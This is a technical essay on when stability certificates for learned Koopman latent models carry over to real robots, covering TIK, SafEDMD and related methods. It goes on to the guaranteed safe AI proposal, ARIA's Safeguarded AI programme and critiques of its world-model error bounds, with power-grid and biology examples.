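The target is stable on the robot if every eigenvalue of S has magnitude less than 1, and unstable if any has magnitude greater than 1. The usual check uses only M. For a robot with 4 state variables and 60 learned features, M has 64 rows and S has 4.

### Perfect predictions and a wrong verdict

Abuduweili and Liu's appendix has a one-variable example:

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u.

Without control, a small x grows by 10% per step. Take z₁ = x and z₂ = x² as the latent state, and suppose that training has produced the model

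z₁⁺ = 1.1z₁ + 0.2z₂ + u

z₂⁺ = −0.1z₁ + 0.9z₂ − 0.75u.

Given any measured x, the first equation predicts the next x exactly. The second equation describes the change in x² poorly, but a test of one-step predictions of the physical state would not detect this.

The linear-quadratic regulator for the model is u = −0.022z₁ + 0.863z₂. The eigenvalues of M are 0.95 and 0.38, so the latent loop is stable. On the true system, z₂ is always x², which is negligible near the target, so u ≈ −0.022x there and x grows by a factor of 1.078 per step.

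Starting from x = 0.01, the model and the true system both reach 0.01088 after one step, then diverge on the second. In the model, z₂ is −0.0008, an impossible value for a square, and the controller applies a strong correction that lowers x to 0.01087. On the true system, the encoder computes z₂ = 0.0001, the correction is much weaker, and x rises to 0.01185. After 30 steps, the model predicts 0.003, while the true state is 1.29. Two steps later, the true state is about 14. A trajectory that starts at −0.01 stays bounded but drifts away from the target and settles near −0.073.

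### When stability carries over

The example fails because the second equation has the wrong slopes at the target. There x² is flat, so its next value should not depend on small changes in x or u, but the model gives it slopes of −0.1 and −0.75. The relevant mismatch for a given controller is

E = JS − MJ,

the difference between moving the true system one step and then encoding, and encoding first and then moving the latent model one step.

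Suppose the true loop multiplies some small displacement v by λ at each step, so that Sv = λv. Then (λI − M)Jv = Ev. If E is zero, every eigenvalue of the true loop is also an eigenvalue of the latent loop's matrix M, so if the latent loop is stable, the true system is stable near the target.

Exact matching is more than the proof needs. Let μ be the latent loop's complex stability radius, the discrete-time version of the one computed for the oscillator. Abuduweili and Liu's transfer theorem guarantees that the true system is stable near the target if M is stable and

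|E| < μ.

The proof uses that z contains x itself, so Jv is at least as long as v. An unstable λ would then require a mismatch of size μ or more. In the example, |E| is 0.083 and μ is about 0.023, smaller than the 0.05 margin one might infer from the largest eigenvalue of M, 0.95.

Correcting the second equation to z₂⁺ = 0.9z₂ makes the mismatch zero. The regulator for the corrected model is u = −0.703z₁ − 0.199z₂, and near the target x is now multiplied by 0.397 at each step. Because the new equation ignores the control, it still describes x² badly away from the target, but its slopes at the target are right.

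### Latent models that are stable by construction

Some methods force A to be stable so that long predictions cannot grow without bound. This is sensible for a system that settles on its own, but it makes exact matching impossible at an unstable rest point. If the uncontrolled system multiplies a displacement v by 1.1, a model with the right slopes must multiply Jv by 1.1, so A must have an eigenvalue of 1.1. The errors in A and B can cancel for a particular K, so a model with a stable A may still yield a stabilizing controller, but a designer can't count on this cancellation.

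*Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics* (Feng, 2026) builds a stable latent matrix into the model and proves an ISS-type bound on the latent state, with an explicit gain. Feng extends the analysis to the physical state by treating the model's error as a disturbance. The resulting bound on the prediction error grows with the square root of the length of the run, so it doesn't prove that the true system settles.

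### Forty failures and forty successes

Abuduweili and Liu tested the usual check on four simulated systems that fall over without control: a cart balancing one pole (in two different simulators), a cart balancing two poles, and an upright double pendulum with a motor at each joint. They trained ten standard Koopman models for each system. All 40 controllers were stable on their latent models but unstable on the simulated systems.

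On the cart with two poles, one of these controllers started from a tilt of 0.6 degrees. The latent model predicted that the poles would return to upright, but in the simulation they fell. Varying the regulator's penalty on control over several orders of magnitude left 39 of the 40 controllers unstable at every setting.

Abuduweili and Liu's own method, Tangent-Invariant Koopman (TIK), estimates A₀ and B₀ from recorded data near the target, then constructs A and B to match these estimates exactly throughout training. All 40 TIK controllers were stable on the simulated systems. The table gives the number of stable controllers for each method.

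| Method | Cart with one pole (20 models) | Cart with two poles (10) | Double pendulum (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard, with a penalty on feature errors | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| Deep Koopman with control | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Stable operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural model, linearized at each step | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| TIK | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The "stable operator" and "stable embedding" methods force the latent model to be stable. The penalty in the second row lowers the average error in the learned features over the training data. This helps on the easier systems but doesn't guarantee the right slopes at the target.

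Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to stability. On one cart-pole simulator, the standard and penalized models had similar errors over 14 steps (0.013 and 0.012), but all ten standard controllers failed and all ten penalized ones worked. The two groups differed in their mismatch, whose median fell from 134 to at most 0.34 with the penalty.

The penalized models also show how conservative the transfer theorem is. With the strongest penalty tested, the median mismatch on that cart-pole was 0.09. The latent loop's largest eigenvalue was typically 0.984, which limits μ to at most 1 − 0.984 = 0.016. Because the mismatch is larger than this, the theorem can't certify a typical controller of this kind, although all ten were stable.

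TIK's success near the target is less surprising than it looks in the table because, with the right slopes, its feedback at the target is the same as that of a linear-quadratic regulator for the fitted A₀ and B₀, which needs no encoder. The learned features can improve on that regulator only farther away. They did so when a cart had to swing a pole up from hanging. With 2 milliseconds of planning per step, TIK succeeded in every run and a fitted linear model in half of them, though Abuduweili and Liu tuned two of the planner's search settings only for TIK. On the cart with two poles, TIK with predictive control succeeded in 83% of runs and the fitted linear model in 90%.

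### Checking stability from recorded data

The experiments took the true slopes from the simulator, which an engineer with a real robot can't do. Abuduweili and Liu therefore derive a test that uses only recorded data. It computes S from the fitted slopes and bounds the error in that estimate. If the bound is below the real stability radius of the fitted loop, the fitted and true loops are either both stable or both unstable.

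Estimating a slope requires a compromise. With one variable, measurements at distance r on either side of the target give a slope error of at most

Lr/2 + ε/r,

where L bounds the curvature of the rule of motion and ε bounds the measurement noise. Curvature spoils distant measurements and noise spoils close ones. The best distance is √(2ε/L), where the error bound is √(2Lε), so halving the bound takes measurements four times as precise.

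Abduweili and Liu report results for seven cart-pole settings. All 20 TIK controllers passed in six of them, and no standard controller passed in any. In the remaining setting, a cart with two poles and noise of one millionth, all the TIK controllers were stable but none passed. That is very little noise for a real sensor, since a 16-bit angle sensor reads in steps of about 0.0001 radians.

The test was also inconclusive in all 150 cases on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The fitted loops had a stability radius of at most 0.00044, smaller than the error bound. The robot's feet also make and break contact with the ground, which violates the smoothness assumption. The robot recovered its posture in 77% of runs with a Koopman model without slope matching and in 67% with TIK, so matching slopes at the target does not always give the better controller.

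Even the cases that passed are not proven, because Abuduweili and Liu estimated the curvature bound from data. In one setting, their estimate was too low in 20 of 100 fits.

### Proportional error bounds on the features

Slope matching guarantees stability only in some neighbourhood of the target, which may be tiny. Bounding the latent prediction error over a whole region can guarantee stability in a larger neighbourhood. Shang and colleagues assume that the latent model's error after one step under the regulator is at most k|x|. The true system is then exponentially stable near the target if k is small enough, though they don't compute how small. The proof uses the regulator's optimal cost as the Lyapunov function and is much the same as Kuntz and Rawlings's for predictive control.

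This condition is closely related to the one in the transfer theorem, because very close to the target the smallest valid k is essentially |E|. A bound on the error in x alone would not be enough, because in the one-variable example that error is zero and the whole mismatch is in the prediction of x².

Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024), in *SafEDMD*, turn such a bound into a design method. Their latent model is bilinear, meaning that the effect of the control can depend on the features. They assume that the error in the next features is at most

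c_x|Φ(x)| + c_u|u|

throughout a region, with Φ(0) = 0. A convex optimization then searches for a controller and a quadratic function of the features that decreases under every error within this bound. If it finds them, a sublevel set of that function is invariant on the true system, and every state in it converges to the target. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) extends the design to limit how strongly disturbances affect the controlled system.

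The hard part is justifying c_x and c_u. One source of error is the limited number of samples. Strässer and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, this error is bounded by a term that shrinks like 1/√(δN) for N random samples, plus a term that depends on the length of the time step. The other source is the finite list of features, and more data cannot remove the error it causes. For this error they assume a proportional bound, which holds automatically if the list is exact.

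Strässer and colleagues model an inverted pendulum using its angle θ, its angular velocity ω and sin θ. The model isn't exact, because sin θ changes at the rate ω cos θ, which is not a linear combination of these three functions. With N = 6,000 samples and δ = 0.05, they set both constants to 0.0003. The rate 1/√(δN) is about 0.058 here, but the theorem doesn't specify the factor multiplying it, so the rate doesn't justify the chosen value. The measurements also contain noise of up to 0.01, which the theorem doesn't cover, though they expect the theorem to extend to noisy data. In simulation, their controller brought the pendulum to rest from the certified region, while a linear-quadratic regulator built on a linear Koopman model from the same data did not.

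Schimperna and colleagues avoid the assumption about the list by placing one feature at each of many points spread over the region. If the true rule of motion is smooth enough, the error shrinks as the points get closer together. They also force the model to be exact at the target, which makes the error bound proportional. With the features used in their simulations, the constant of proportionality shrinks as the square root of the spacing. Halving the constant requires points four times closer together, which means 16 times as many points for two state variables and about 4,000 times as many for six.

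Schimperna and colleagues' theorem guarantees that predictive control with the Koopman model stabilizes the true system if the model error is small enough and the prediction horizon is long enough. Like Moldenhauer and colleagues' theorem, it assumes a bound on the cost of reaching the target. Schimperna and colleagues advise reading the result qualitatively because its formulas for the tolerated error and the required horizon are generally conservative.

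| Method | What the designer must know about the true system | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| TIK with the data test | bounds on curvature and noise near the target | some neighbourhood of the target |
| SafEDMD | error constants for all features across the region | a computed region, with a chosen probability |
| Schimperna and colleagues | smoothness, and a bound on the cost of reaching the target | a region, if the data are dense enough |

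All three methods also need the exact rest point and the control that holds the system there. If a robot arm picks up an unknown load, both may change, and the proofs of convergence to the old target no longer apply.

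## Guaranteed safe AI: certificates that rest on a world model

An engineer can weigh the load in a robot arm's gripper and correct the model of the arm. Some AI researchers want proofs about much more than a robot's motion, such as an AI system's effects on a power grid, on patients or on the people who read its answers. The model in such a proof has to describe all of these effects, and someone has to bound its error.

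Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general design with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state, and the proof must hold for every distribution in the set. A Lyapunov certificate with an error bound fits this pattern. If the predicted next state F(x) is wrong by at most ε, the world model allows every next state within ε of F(x), and a robust invariant set proves that the system stays safe. Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers that provably keep a system in a safe region, though they don't mention Lyapunov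 or barrier functions by name.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Agreement with models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that experts audit in full | Expert judgement |
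| 4 | Verified abstractions of the laws of physics | A proof, given those laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No model is needed |

Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, which is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed system can do. For the ball in honey, this model might have only two states, "within 10 cm" and "beyond 10 cm". It can leave out the change from "within" to "beyond" only if the push on the ball stays below 10 cm per second. Proving the abstraction sound therefore still requires a bound on the push, even though the abstraction is simpler than the ball's equation.

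### A probability of being wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate how model error weakens a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe on the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here ε is a probability instead of the size of an error. To guarantee 99.9% safety for a year with one step per second, ε must be below about 3 in 100 billion. Establishing this from tests alone with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 years of operation without a wrong prediction, even if all steps are statistically alike. Longer steps allow a larger ε but yield fewer observations per year, so the test would still take about 3,000 years.

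A world model that returns a set is wrong only when the truth falls outside the set. A designer can therefore lower ε by enlarging the set, but the proof then has to cover more possibilities and may fail.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to build such systems since mid-2024, with £59 million and Dalrymple as the first director. A call for proposals from ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams working on safety-critical applications and planned a second phase of £8.4 million. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks as examples. One team has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

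The programme has since changed. Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning, for which it had set aside £18 million, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA later dropped the second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-phase projects will run to completion. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), by the current director, Ammann, describes a programme that runs until the end of 2027 and builds tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals.

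ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks. The change also makes model error easier to handle, because a program's code defines its rule of motion exactly and most of the remaining error is in the hardware and surrounding systems. Success with software would therefore be little evidence that anyone can bound the error in a model of a clinical trial.

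The new plan uses Lyapunov functions as certificates. Ammann calls them the canonical example of a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check, so an AI system can search for one and a small trusted program can check it. The plan also includes barrier functions and, for random systems, supermartingales, which are the counterpart of Lyapunov functions. A supermartingale is a quantity V whose expected next value is never more than its current value. If V is never negative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

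Now suppose that model error can raise the expected value of V by up to δ per step. The probability of reaching 1,000 within n steps is then at most

(1 + nδ)/1,000.

For δ = 0.001, this is 0.2% after 1,000 steps, but after 999,000 steps it is 100% and the proof guarantees nothing. A certificate avoids this growth if it proves an expected decrease of at least δ until the system reaches its target. The trusted program can check that decrease on the model, but δ has to come from knowledge of the real system.

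### The objection from biology and people

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that no such knowledge exists for most of the AI threats that matter. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and even the world models in self-driving cars are rough approximations. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

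Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years. The body's starting state is also unknown. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biology some proposals need would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

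These figures show that exact simulation is infeasible, but a certificate does not require it. Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct as long as the temperature does so, and that prediction may be enough for a safety proof. Such a model also needs less information about the starting state than an exact one.

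Someone still has to show that the temperature stays below 50. One proposal is to derive such limits from physics. In the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argues that known physics covers all ordinary experience and that engineers' models build on it. Another participant adds that each simplification loses accuracy in a known way. A third disagrees, arguing that approximations are specific to each application and that nobody could use quantum field theory alone to predict how water freezes under pressure. If the third participant is right, most error bounds have to come from measurements, like the truck's, and few systems can reach Level 4.

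Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a system can act successfully without a bound on its model's error. Ammann's own example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that models the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, yet nobody has certified a bound on the simulation's error.

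They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't provide a value for ε.

### People as a set of possible actions

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do, without predicting what they will do. The truck's safety filter already worked this way. Its design assumes the vehicle ahead may brake at any rate up to 10 m/s² and does not model why its driver brakes. The driver can affect the truck only through the vehicle's motion, which its tyres and brakes limit.

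Ammann accepts that electrical grids and supply chains are good candidates for the approach, but that chatbots are not, and nor are problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. This concedes part of Dickson's case but does not settle which systems between a grid and a chatbot allow a useful bound.

### An error bound for a power grid

A grid's frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. Suppose that reserves respond with 4 gigawatts (GW) for each hertz of deviation, and that each gigawatt of imbalance changes the frequency by 0.2 Hz per second. If y is the deviation and P the unplanned imbalance, then

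dy/dt = 0.2(P − 4y).

This is the same equation as for the ball in honey, with different constants. The frequency stays within 0.5 Hz of its target as long as the error |P| never exceeds 2 GW.

A regulator who knows the two constants can also check the bound with only a frequency meter. If the frequency is 0.1 Hz low and falling by 0.1 Hz per second, the equation gives P = −0.9 GW, which is less than half the budget in magnitude. The bound must hold at every level of demand and in every kind of weather, so past measurements are not enough by themselves. But the operator also knows the size of every power station and can work out the largest loss that a single failure would cause. Reserves that respond late would add a state that the model lacks, like the lag in Rohrs's plant, and the operator would have to test for it.

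If two stations of 1.2 GW fail simultaneously, the imbalance exceeds the bound. The frequency starts to fall at 0.48 Hz per second and reaches its limit in about 2.2 seconds. A monitor can infer the size of the loss from the initial rate of fall almost immediately, and if it disconnects 0.4 GW of demand before the 2.2 seconds are up, the frequency stays within its limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann both propose this kind of runtime monitoring, which compares observations with the model and switches to a simpler backup if they disagree. In a comment on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but the guarantee depends on the 2 GW bound, and the monitor checks whether that bound holds. The backup also needs its own error bound and enough time to act. With half as many generators spinning, the frequency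 would change twice as fast and the monitor would have only about 1.1 seconds.

People are also part of this system, since millions of customers switch appliances on and off. Their choices mostly average out, but if an AI system set electricity prices for a million 7 kW car chargers, they might all switch on together and add 7 GW. A bound measured before the AI system began setting prices would not cover this.

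### A virus and a reader

In reply to Dickson's biological example, Ammann suggests proving that a virus cannot infect humans by modelling whether any pair of a viral protein and a human cell-surface protein could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would be harmless, and this could be shown without simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider defence built on it is beyond current capabilities.

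An ε can be defined for the part of this model that covers binding between proteins, because a laboratory can compare a predicted binding energy with a measured one. At body temperature, an error of 6 kilojoules per mole changes the predicted strength of binding about tenfold. Checking a virus with 10 proteins against a list of 3,000 surface proteins would involve 30,000 pairs. The bound would also have to cover sequences that nobody has made yet, and a statistical bound on typical sequences gives little protection against someone who searches for an exception.

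A bound on binding energy also doesn't cover harm that occurs without a virus entering a cell by itself. Dickson gives the example of DNA that someone inserts into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower guarantee, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its world model would have to describe the machine but not the human body. Dickson points out that a buyer would still have to know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can link a proof to a device, but they cannot measure errors in a model of the device's surroundings.

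For a chatbot, it isn't even clear what to measure. Dickson notes that a user may post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer cannot know in advance whose minds to model. The state would have to include all these people's beliefs, and nobody has defined a way to represent those beliefs as a list of numbers or to measure the distance between the predicted and the real ones. A world model that allowed readers to believe and do anything would be sound, but the verifier would then reject every answer to which some possible reaction was harmful.

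Institutions pose a similar problem. ARIA has funded a project to develop research on formal models of society. Ammann writes that models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics may need to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. Several models can be consistent with the same evidence and still predict different effects of a new policy. A survey can measure how far an answer moves average opinion on one question, but a bound on that average doesn't limit what any single reader does next.
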